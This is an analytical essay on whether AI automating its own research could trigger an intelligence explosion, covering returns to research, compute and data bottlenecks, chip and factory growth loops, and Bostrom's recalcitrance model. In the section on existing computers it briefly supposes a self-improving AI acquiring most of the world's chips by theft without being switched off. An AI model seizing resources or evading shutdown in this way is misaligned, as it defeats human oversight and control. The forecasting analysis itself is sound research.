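The last weakness affects the answer most. The computing power researchers used for experiments grew along with their numbers, so a study that counts only people credits them alone for discoveries that also needed more chips.

Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year while staff numbers double. If staff are the only input counted, r is 1.58. Now suppose that computing power for research grows 3.3-fold a year and accounts for two-thirds of the cost, which fits an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of spending, because a laboratory that spends its money well will divide it so that an extra dollar brings the same benefit whichever input it buys. With these weights, total effort grows about 2.8-fold a year, and r falls to 1.07.

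The figure could be much lower for an agency with a fixed number of chips. If better algorithms increase only the amount of thinking, and thinking keeps its one-third weight, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises total effort by a third of 1 per cent. The return that matters for acceleration is then a third of 1.07, or about 0.36.

Forethought replies that better algorithms have also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If each gain in efficiency allowed proportionally more experiments as well as more thinking, the return would go back up to 1.07. The return would also be higher than 0.36 if extra thinking could make up for a shortage of experiments, for instance by choosing better ones.

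## Whether research is held back by experiments, computing power and data

Once AI can do research, an agency can multiply its thinking almost at once. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses roughly 500,000 of them on a task that would take a researcher a working day. If systems as able as the best researchers needed no more computing power than today's, OpenAI could run about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so the amount of thinking they put into research would grow at least a thousandfold. But researchers test most ideas about AI by training models, and the company would have no more chips for these experiments than before.

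### How well thinking replaces experiments

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to describe how easily one input makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a laboratory that keeps its costs down responds by using 2 per cent more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. The usual formula for combining two inputs treats σ as constant:

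F = [γ · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is total research effort, which replaces the number of researchers in Jones's equation. E is the amount of experimentation, L is the amount of thinking, and γ is the weight given to experiments. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = E^γ · L^(1−γ).

With equal weights and σ at 0.5, the formula becomes F = 1/(0.5/E + 0.5/L). If E and L both start at 1, a thousand times more thinking shrinks 0.5/L from 0.5 to 0.0005 but leaves 0.5/E at 0.5. Effort therefore rises only from 1 to just under 2, and even unlimited thinking could not raise it above 2.

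The table shows how much depends on σ. The last column assumes that A doubles every six months with today's effort, that thinking rises a thousandfold overnight and then grows in step with A, and that the amount of experimentation stays fixed. As before, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5.

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the thinking | Effort with unlimited thinking | Time for ten doublings of A |
|---|---|---|---|
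| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 30 years |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times | 17 years |
| 0.833 | 10 times | 32 times | 7 years |
| 1 | 32 times | no limit | 16 months |
| 2 | 266 times | no limit | 7 weeks |

In the earlier examples, raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cut the time for ten doublings by a little under half. Raising σ from 0.5 to 2 cuts it by a factor of more than 200.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when acceleration can sustain itself if the number of chips is fixed:

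- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ equals 1, r multiplied by the weight of thinking has to be above 1. With equal weights, r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. A fixed human staff would then accelerate without any help from AI, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

Growth can be fast without meeting these conditions. In the table's row for σ = 1, r times the weight of thinking is only 0.6, so each doubling takes longer than the last, but the agency makes a thousandfold gain in 16 months.

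### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu also made a first estimate of σ for AI research. They compiled 27 yearly records for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Each record contains the firm's headcount, average wage, the rental price of the chips it probably used, and the computing power it used to train its models. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and σ measures how strongly the firms responded by using more of it per employee.

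The first version of the calculation gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, a firm uses about six times as much computing power per employee each time wages double relative to the price of computing. Thinking would then be a good substitute for computing power, and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

This version does not account for growth in the size of models. An experiment near the size of a leading model in 2016 would be tiny beside one trained in 2024. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace computing power with the number of experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest models. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. σ cannot be negative in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, research needs thinking and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra thinking without more experiments adds nothing.

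The same history supports opposite conclusions about whether firms can substitute between computing power and staff. Computing power became cheap and firms bought far more of it per employee, which suggests they can substitute easily. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Firms kept paying for these experiments instead of shifting their spending towards staff, which suggests they cannot substitute at all.

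Neither estimate is secure, because the firms do not publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same in every firm and every year, so one of the second version's two inputs never varies. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second version badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 per cent of the computing power for research and development and final training runs took 10 per cent. An incorrect ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the firms knows whether it did.

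The higher estimate also depends on the method, falling to 1.49 if the records start in 2020 and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, though 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, which is within its margin of error. At 0.89 and equal weights, unlimited thinking could still raise research effort about 300-fold, so a value slightly below 1 would not hold an agency back much at first.

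Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, examine the intermediate case, in which σ is 1, and take the weights from spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, so computing's share was 59 per cent. Including staff shareholdings gives about 75 per cent, and they settle on two-thirds for computing. A thousand times more thinking then raises effort 10-fold instead of 32-fold, and the return that matters for acceleration is again only a third of r. Tadepalli lists their central estimate of r for language models as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. A third of the central estimate is 0.63, and a third of even the highest is only 1.07.

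Work from 2026 has not resolved the question. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and give no figure of their own. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, but takes it from *GATE* and applies it to substitution between different research tasks.

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of such records will help. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies can afford the second test, because it requires training runs at the frontier.

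### Doing more with the same chips

Sceptics of an explosion often take σ from other industries. Epoch, for example, cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) argues that such figures are a poor guide to AI research, where he thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

One reason is that economists often measure σ from changes of only about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas automation would change that ratio by a factor of thousands. They also tend to measure σ over short periods. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers gains little at first, but it can later reorganise to make better use of them. Charles Jones has suggested that σ approaches 1 in the long run for this reason. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work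 in days or weeks.

The industrial figures also reflect the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median. Their median answer was six times. But a σ of 0.7 implies that even unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up research only about fivefold. Davidson considers any limit below tenfold implausible, because better researchers could run smaller experiments, design them more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and make all the supporting software more efficient.

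Like Forethought, he also argues that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips, which can train twice as many models of a given ability when A doubles. If experiments and thinking both grow in step with A, a low σ slows research but no longer prevents acceleration. The ten doublings in the table would then take 29 months instead of 30 years with σ at 0.5, and about five months instead of 16 with σ at 1.

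### Results that appear only at full scale

Reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability speeds up research only if models of that ability remain worth testing. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1 per cent as much computing power as the leading training run. An agency with a fixed number of chips would use a better algorithm to train a better model on the same chips, so the smallest informative experiment would need as many chips as before. The agency could not run more informative experiments, and ten doublings would again take 30 years with σ at 0.5.

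Some evidence suggests that scale matters in this way. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly improves large training runs but helps small ones relatively little. A laboratory that tested it only on very small models could have underestimated it. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports more generally that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate.

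Davidson answers that frontier-sized experiments may not be necessary, because researchers might predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones. He also argues that frontier training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power over the past decade, so the number of near-frontier experiments must have fallen. Algorithms kept improving anyway. A commenter on the post doubted that this holds within each company, since one that raised its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million could have spent more on experiments too, and still have run hundreds of them at a thousandth of full size.

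Whitfill and Wu include the skill of extrapolating from small runs in their second version. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the full size, it can carry out a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full run. A constant level of this skill would not change their conditions for an explosion, but an agency could also use its extra thinking to improve the skill. With σ at 0.5 and a thousand times more thinking, relying on experiments a tenth as large would raise research effort from 2 times to 20 times its starting level. This could not go on forever, as Davidson accepts that researchers might learn nothing from a run a billionth the size of the largest.

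In the comments on the post, Ryan Greenblatt objected to the idea that more or better thinking would now add little to research. He imagined a company with OpenAI's chips whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If that company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly, he saw no reason why the benefits of better thinking should stop at OpenAI's current level. Davidson replied that today's researchers complain of too few chips, while the slower company's staff would not, so a lack of experiments may already limit research more than a lack of thinking. But he still considered Greenblatt's argument probably the best one against a bottleneck in frontier-sized experiments.

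Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. He expects a shortage of computing power to have little effect until the amount of thinking has grown by several orders of magnitude. But if the amount of experimentation is fixed, ten doublings would take anywhere from about 16 months to seven years across his preferred range for σ. The speed of these doublings therefore depends at least as much on whether small experiments stay useful as on the exact value of σ.

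### Where new data come from

Models also need data to learn from. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. This matters less if an agency can produce its own data, which is easiest when a computer can check the answers.

In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt many problems and train on the solutions that pass a check. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours by learning from simulated games. An agency can make as much of this data as its chips allow. Much research on algorithms is similar, since an AI can change a training program, run it and measure whether the result improved.

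Other research skills are harder to practise. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, the researcher Tom Reed argues that much of the knowledge needed to choose promising projects, run huge computing clusters or manufacture chips is unwritten. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, he expects the agency would need months of recordings and fail at its first attempt to learn from them. He thinks such delays could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds simulated tasks for training AI, told Transformer that there are too few human experts to design good tasks quickly.

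Davidson replied that an agency could instead find a way to learn from less data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the experience that self-driving cars have needed, so it must be possible to learn far more efficiently. This does not show how long an agency would need to discover how, and Reed thinks automated researchers will struggle to invent new ways of learning. However, copies of an AI would have a clear advantage over human experts, because every copy could learn from every experiment. If an advance takes 1,000 experiments, a human expert might see only ten of them up close.

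Spending more could also ease the shortage of data. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers and tens of billions on computing power, so an agency could buy several times as much data without greatly changing its total budget. Ho and Whitfill add that AI systems could check, filter and generate data themselves. This would matter a great deal if better data turn out to explain most past progress in software.

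In biology and other experimental sciences, many questions can be answered only by experiment. A faster mind can choose better experiments, but it cannot make cells grow as fast as a program runs. This limits an agency's broad capabilities more than the narrow ones it needs to improve its algorithms. It could therefore become a superb AI researcher within months and still have to learn much of chemistry at the pace of laboratory experiments.

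### Tasks that only people can do

The calculations above assume that AI can do all the thinking that research requires. Until it can, human work could become the scarce input. Charles Jones compares the tasks that still need people to weak links in a chain. Strengthening the other links helps less and less, because the chain still breaks at its weakest point.

Tadepalli derives the resulting limit. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and its labour is unlimited, the most research that L people can support is:

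L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ describes how easily more work on one research task makes up for less work on another. If σ is zero and AI does 90 per cent of the tasks, people can concentrate on the remaining 10 per cent. Each of those tasks then gets ten times as much human attention, so total research can rise tenfold. With a higher σ, abundant AI work on the other tasks can make up for part of the shortage of human work.

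| Share of tasks AI can do | Most research possible, σ = 0 | Most research possible, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 130,000 times |

The last few per cent of tasks therefore matter far out of proportion to their number. Tadepalli estimates how quickly AI will take them over by combining METR's time horizon with the lengths of the tasks METR uses to measure it. On this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. With today's research effort, better software alone would double the horizon about every nine months. An agency that had automated 90 per cent of its research would reach 98 per cent after two such doublings, raising the limit from 10 times to about 60 times even if σ were zero.

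In Tadepalli's simulations, tasks still left to people were the only obstacle to an explosion in 7 per cent of cases, and slow growth in the supply of AI labour was the only obstacle in 37 per cent. But the model leaves out experiments, and it assumes that the tasks left to people differ from the others only in being longer. If a short task such as recognising a promising idea proves unusually hard to automate, it could hold research back long after AI can complete projects that take months.

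### What the agency would have to wait for

An agency can improve itself even if some kinds of research are held back. Davidson points out that it can choose whichever kind makes the best use of abundant thinking, and some kinds need few large experiments. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. The agency could make many improvements of this kind quickly, but some would soon run out. Cunningham and colleagues note that software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

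The agency could make up for a shortage of text by generating problems with checkable answers, and for a shortage of experts by hiring them while its own systems learned from their work. It could do less to speed up feedback from the physical world, which arrives only as fast as the process under study. It would also have to wait for a large training run to test new methods that work only in large models. It could test many such methods in the same run, but it would be harder to tell which of them had helped. The agency would need more chips to run more full-scale tests at once without slowing each one.

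## Building more chips, factories and power plants

An agency that needs more computing power can take over existing computers or have new ones made. Taking over existing computers requires only a contract or a theft and might take a few weeks, but the agency can do it only once, because it can't acquire more computers than the world has already built. New factories can keep adding to the supply for decades, though each round of expansion takes as long as building the factories and manufacturing the computers.

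In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the AI first grows by improving its software and using more existing servers, so it doesn't have to wait for the chip industry. By the time those gains run out, it is intelligent enough to predict how proteins fold, which it must do to design its molecular factories. The later steps look harder than the scenario suggests, since DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of protein structures in 2020 and nobody has yet built a molecular factory.

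### Computers that already exist

Suppose the agency runs on 1 per cent of the world's AI chips and then gets access to all of them. In the earlier example with λ at 0.4 and r at 0.8, having 100 times as much computing power makes research about six times as fast, so ten doublings of A take 2.2 months instead of 13.9, though each doubling still takes longer than the last.

The world's stock of AI chips takes almost four years to grow a hundredfold at the recent pace of 3.3-fold a year. The agency has in effect gained that much growth at once, but it cannot repeat the gain.

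A real agency would get less than the whole stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that as an AI company earns more, it can afford more chips without raising their price much, and that this is already happening. But an agency that wanted most of the world's chips would have to outbid everyone else who uses them, or steal them without anyone switching them off.

Brains grew only fourfold during human evolution, which Yudkowsky takes as a sign that existing hardware could support large gains. He says he knows relatively little about the returns to size, however.

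### Loops that run through factories

Once the agency has used up the existing supply, it can improve its hardware in three ways. The times in the table are rough, and the last row's figure for full automation comes from an estimate discussed below.

| Loop | What goes in | What comes out | Time for one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chip designs for existing factories | Engineering work and simulation | More computation from each new chip | Months to a few years |
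| Better manufacturing technology | Research, prototypes and new machine tools | Finer or cheaper circuits | Years, or decades for a new way of printing circuits |
| More factories and power plants | Materials, energy, machines and labour | More chips, and the power to run them | Years today, perhaps one year with full automation |

A better chip design improves only the chips that factories have yet to make, whereas a better algorithm can run on every chip the agency owns. Suppose factories increase the number of chips by half each year, and a new design doubles the performance of each new chip. After a year, total computing power is 2 times its starting level, compared with 1.5 times under the old design, so the new design has raised the total by only a third.

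### Returns to chip research

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the research behind it. They divided total research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly skilled workers to find how many researchers the money could have paid for. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is the figure Thorstad cites. The rise means that each researcher's productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year, or by half every ten years.

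Even so, chips had the smallest rise in difficulty of the fields where Bloom and colleagues found that progress was getting harder. Assuming λ is 1, they estimate β at 0.2, which matches the r of about 5 calculated earlier. Productivity per researcher fell quickly because demand for better chips was so strong that firms kept hiring more researchers, who used up the easier ideas sooner.

The 18-fold increase depends on whose research is counted. Narrower and broader definitions of the industry give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold, which would put r between about 7.3 and 4.6. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

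These returns suggest that a hardware loop run by AI would accelerate strongly. Suppose AI researchers run on the chips they improve, and the first doubling takes two years. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the one before, so ten doublings take 4.7 years instead of 20 at the historical pace. But if each generation of chips takes at least a year to reach the agency, ten doublings take about 11 years. Both estimates assume that the agency replaces all its chips with each generation and that chip research consists only of thinking.

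More researchers would not help much beyond that point. With λ at 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers would make research about 63 times as fast. They could then double the performance of their designs every 12 days, but no factory could retool that often.

There are also reasons to doubt that an agency would get an r of 5. Chip makers have borrowed ideas from materials science and other fields whose research Bloom and colleagues did not count, and an agency might have to pay for that research too. Transistor counts are also not the same as useful computation, especially since chip makers have recently focused more on saving energy and less on speed.

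### Factories that build factories

Building more of the same chips requires no discoveries. If a complex of mines, power plants, factories and robots can copy itself in a year, the two complexes can make two more the next year. Production then grows exponentially even if nobody has a new idea, whereas software can't keep improving without new ideas. This is one reason to think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software, a claim Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

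Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases of an "industrial explosion". AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines reproduce themselves, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. Better direction would make the existing workforce more productive but could not multiply it quickly, so exponential growth depends on the self-reproducing machines.

Damon Binder estimated how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, published in AI Frontiers. Using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, he found that physical output would double about once a year, compared with once every few decades today.

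A simplified example shows why the figure is so high. Suppose the equipment in an automated economy is worth 100 units and produces 80 units of goods a year. If 10 of those units replace worn-out equipment and the other 70 become new equipment that starts work at once, the economy doubles in about a year. Today's economy cannot grow this fast because people consume most of what it makes and the number of workers grows slowly.

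In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview, Moorhouse (2026) asked Binder about the estimate. According to Forethought's summary of the interview, annual doubling still holds under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation, and scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. Cheap, disposable equipment would also suit a fast-growing economy better. If output of equipment doubles every year, equipment more than five years old makes up only about 3 per cent of the total, so building a machine to last 30 years uses materials that could have gone into making more machines.

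A reader who shared Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. This objection matters less for an agency trying to grow as fast as it can, since the highest achievable rate depends only on what is possible. A more serious problem is that input-output tables describe industries full of human workers. Binder argues that AI able to do cognitive work could do physical work too, because the machinery it needs is relatively easy to build, but someone still has to build the first generation of that machinery at today's pace.

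### From yearly to weekly doubling

Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. To reach that rate, production would have to speed up as it grew, which it could do because manufacturers learn from experience. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled.

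For an economy to go from doubling every year to doubling every week, its growth rate has to rise 52-fold. If one doubling of robots is enough to double the growth rate, the number of robots would also have to grow 52-fold. If it takes three doublings, the number would have to grow about 140,000-fold, and if it takes five, about 380 million-fold. In the last case, the economy might run short of land or energy long before it reached weekly doubling.

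One reader of the post thought the estimate was too slow, because a superintelligent AI would learn more from each doubling of production than people have. Another thought it was too fast, because a self-copying factory powered by solar panels first has to collect the energy to make its copy. If a panel takes six months to collect as much energy as was used to make it, the number of panels could not double in less than about four months, even if all the power went into making more panels that started work at once. Weekly doubling would require panels that collected that energy in about ten days, not counting the energy for mines and robots. An agency could begin with fuel or nuclear power instead, but it would then have to multiply those supplies as well.

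Living things show that physics allows much faster copying. Some bacteria divide about every 20 minutes, and duckweed, a small floating plant that lives on sunlight and dissolved minerals, can double in a few days. Duckweed is the better comparison because bacteria that divide this quickly need rich food made by other organisms. But neither builds anything like a chip factory, which needs extremely pure materials and large, precise machines. Small organisms can also take in energy and materials quickly because they have a large surface area for their size. The comparison therefore supports Yudkowsky's molecular factories more than it supports steel robots, and nobody yet knows how to build molecular factories.

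If bacteria could keep dividing every 20 minutes, the descendants of one cell would outweigh the Earth within two days. Bacteria run out of food long before that, and the growth of a self-copying industry would likewise depend on how fast it could reach new energy and materials.

### Hanson's machine economy

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson used a different method, starting from a standard model of economic growth, and reached a similar speed. Output in his model depends on labour, computers, other capital and the general level of technology. Computers can help workers or, if intelligent enough, replace them. Investors build intelligent machines only once the machines would earn at least what they cost. They can then add as many as they want, so the slow growth of the human population no longer limits output.

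Hanson chose values he considered conservative. The elasticity of output is 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for other capital. General technology improves by 1 per cent a year, and computer prices halve every two years. With these values, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year without intelligent machines, doubling every 16 years, but doubles every 18 months with them.

The increase comes from moving labour's elasticity of 0.25 into the category whose price is falling fast. Computers and machine workers together now have an elasticity of 0.27. Their prices fall at a continuous rate of about 35 per cent a year, which adds 9.4 percentage points to growth, and general technology adds 1 point. Investors put part of the extra output into more machines and capital, so Hanson's formula divides the total of 10.4 by 1 − 0.5 − 0.27, or 0.23, which gives a growth rate of 45 per cent a year.

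If computer prices stopped falling, the same formula would give growth of about 4.3 per cent a year, no faster than before the machines arrived. Most of the growth in this version of the model therefore comes from the assumption that computer prices keep falling regardless of what the machines do.

The doubling time also depends on the other assumptions. If all three elasticities are a fifth higher, output doubles in less than six months. If people keep some jobs, perhaps because customers value being served by a human, and human labour retains an elasticity of 0.05, output doubles every 27 months. Hanson also assumes that investors can produce any kind of capital instantly and that it never wears out. Both assumptions make growth too fast. An economy whose factories took three years to build, for example, could hardly double every six months.

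Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience of production instead of progress coming from outside the model. He set it to match the historical doubling time of 16 years. When machines take over enough work to lower the elasticity for human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, output doubles every 13 months. At 0.24, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating. These small changes have such large effects because the values that reproduce past growth already put the economy very close to the threshold beyond which growth keeps accelerating. Hanson preferred the version with outside progress because he wanted conservative estimates.

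### What limits supply today

The stock of AI chips is already doubling every seven months, faster than Binder's automated industry would. This is possible because AI is still small enough to draw money, factories and electricity away from other uses. An industry that takes 1 per cent of the world's output and doubles its share every year would need all of it in less than seven years. Cunningham and colleagues expect that shortages of power or capital, or slower growth in the wider economy, could hold back the growth of computing power. Once AI can't draw any more resources away from other uses, the stock of chips could grow only as fast as the industries that supply them.

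A data centre needs processors, memory chips and electricity, so it cannot open until the slowest of these arrives. If a new site can get its processors in six months but has to wait three years for a power connection, making chips faster will not help it open any sooner. An agency could avoid some delays by using sites that already have power or by generating its own electricity, but generating it would mean waiting for turbines, transformers or solar panels, and for the factories that make them.

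An automated industry would need huge numbers of robots, but robot production is growing much more slowly than chip production. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that production doubles about every three years, averaged across all types of robot. Production cannot grow much faster than current trends until new factories open. Most parts are not in short supply, but precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast rotation into slow, accurate movement, limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, or nearly five doublings. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise over the coming years as suppliers respond to demand.

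The time needed to build factories, rather than the shortage of reducers, would therefore hold an agency back at first. Even if AI took over all the planning tomorrow, robot production would grow at close to its old pace until those factories were ready.

### What more hardware does for software

If the number of chips grows at a steady rate, growth in A settles at a steady rate too, even when r is below 1:

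g_A = g_C · r / (1 − r)

Here g_A is the growth rate of A and g_C is the growth rate of computing power. The table gives the resulting doubling time of A.

| Computing power doubles every | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 months | 7.6 weeks | 3.4 weeks |
| 1 year | 1 year | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 3 years | 3 years | 9 months | 4 months |

Growth can take years to approach these rates. But even with r below 1, as long as hardware keeps growing, software can improve several times as fast.

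Hardware growth also relieves a shortage of experiments. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5 and a thousand times more thinking, ten doublings of A took about 30 years because the amount of experimentation stayed fixed. If experimentation doubled every year along with the number of chips, the ten doublings would take about six years, or a little over four if it doubled every seven months.

For progress to accelerate by itself, better AI also has to speed up the supply of chips. When income from AI pays for chips and data, Cunningham and colleagues show, this happens if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1. The following values are invented:

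- The software loop contributes r, here 0.8.
- If AI that is 1 per cent more capable raises income by 0.3 per cent, and 1 per cent more training chips and data raise capability by 0.5 per cent, the training loop contributes 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15.
- If 1 per cent more chips for research raise the speed of software progress by 0.2 per cent, and β is 0.5, the research loop contributes 0.3 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 0.12. (This assumes that capability rises in proportion to A.)

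The total is 1.07, so growth accelerates even though the software loop alone would slow down. The condition doesn't account for how long the chips take to arrive. Cunningham and colleagues omit the income loops from their calibration partly because they expect them to be slower. An agency in this position would make its first software gains quickly and then slow down. Its progress would speed up again only as new chips arrived, at a pace that depended on how fast more factories and power plants could be built.

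If r is above 1, the physical loops matter much less at first. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, software improves a thousandfold in 7.5 months. The world's stock of chips would only about double in that time, and a factory the agency started building on the first day would probably still be under construction.

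## How a rational agency would divide its resources

Money spent on a factory cannot also go to running AI researchers, buying data or renting computers. Most earlier estimates followed one loop at a time, but a rational agency would run several and decide how much to put into each. Its rate of return is at least that of the best single loop, because it can always put everything into that loop. A mixture usually earns a higher return, since the return on any one use tends to fall as it takes a larger share of the resources.

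### Equal returns at the margin

Yudkowsky gives the economist's rule for the best mixture of thinking and experiments. If one more chip brings more progress in experiments than in thinking, the agency gains by moving a chip from thinking to experiments. Each move lowers the return on further experiments and raises the return on further thinking, so the agency stops when the two returns are equal.

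Suppose the speed of progress is thinking^0.6 × experiments^0.4, and both run on one fixed stock of chips. The best split gives 60 per cent of the chips to thinking and 40 per cent to experiments. If thinking gets 90 per cent instead, an extra chip would add six times as much progress in experiments as in thinking. Progress is then about 27 per cent slower than under the best split, and each doubling takes more than a third longer. Smaller errors matter much less, and an even split slows progress by only 2 per cent. The agency can do nearly as well as possible with only a rough idea of the returns to thinking and experiments.

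Moving chips between thinking and experiments also eases a shortage of experiments. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, a thousand times more thinking only doubled research effort, because experimentation stayed fixed. If the same chips can do either job, the agency would cut the share used for thinking from half to about 3 per cent and use the rest for experiments. Effort would then rise 3.8-fold instead of twofold. Without more chips, even unlimited thinking could not raise effort more than fourfold.

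### Quick gains and slow ones

An agency that can reinvest its gains must also consider how long each investment takes. Yudkowsky compares an investment that returns 100-fold in a year with one that returns 1.001-fold in an hour. If the agency can repeat the hourly gain all year, its capability rises about 6,300-fold. This is why the AI in his explosion scenario starts with its own code and existing servers.

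The comparison depends on how long the quick gains last. Capability would take 192 days to rise 100-fold from these gains. If they run out after three months, it will have risen only ninefold, and the agency would wish it had started some slower projects earlier.

An agency in a hurry would immediately order anything with a long delivery time and postpone work that consists of thinking, which it could finish faster once it was more capable. Suppose a factory needs 12 months of design at the agency's starting speed, followed by six months of construction that more intelligence cannot shorten. If design starts at once, the factory opens in 18 months. If the agency first spends three months making itself nine times as fast, it finishes the design in about 40 more days, and the factory opens after a little over ten months. But if the design already exists, spending those three months on self-improvement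 before construction only delays the opening.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined effort and difficulty in a simple model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once the system does nearly all the work of improving itself, optimisation power is roughly equal to its own intelligence, I. Growth then depends on how recalcitrance changes as I rises. In the table, I starts at 1 and initially rises at one unit a year.

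| Recalcitrance | Growth | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to I | Straight line | 9 years | 999 years |
| Constant | Exponential | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Falls in proportion to 1/I | Singular | 0.9 years | Just under 1 year |

These are special cases of the growth equation dA/dt = k·A^p, with p at 0, 1 and 2 and intelligence in place of efficiency.

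Bostrom also considered recalcitrance separately for each way of improving a mind. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, he thought it could be low for hardware, because a project might buy far more of it, and for knowledge, because an AI could read the whole internet. He found it hard to judge for algorithms. He noted that recalcitrance could drop suddenly when one method overtakes another. For example, if an established method scores 100 and improves by 1 per cent a year, while a newer one scores 10 and doubles every year, the best score rises slowly for more than three years and then doubles annually. An agency that tracked both methods would expect this and could move resources to the newer one before it took the lead.

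Bostrom concluded that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years, though he did not rule out decades. A commenter on the guide replied that developers would probably have used cheap hardware and internet text long before AI reached human level. This has since proved true of text, because language models train on much of the internet. With those resources already in use, the case for a fast transition depends mainly on a very large rise in optimisation power, and the commenter found Bostrom's argument for such a rise too qualitative.

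Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, makes a more general objection. He models an agent that predicts by revising the probability of each hypothesis as data arrive. It can improve the accuracy or speed of its calculations, its starting beliefs, or its data. Its calculations can at most be perfectly accurate, hardware limits their speed, and the agent can choose better starting beliefs intelligently only by learning from data. Benthall infers that it would mostly need faster hardware and better data, which it cannot get by modifying itself. If these became harder to find as it grew more intelligent, its intelligence could grow at most linearly.

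His argument applies more to an isolated system than to a rational agency, which can buy hardware and collect data. Even if there is a limit, it could be far away. Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 in seven years, so there was plenty of room for improvement in 2019.
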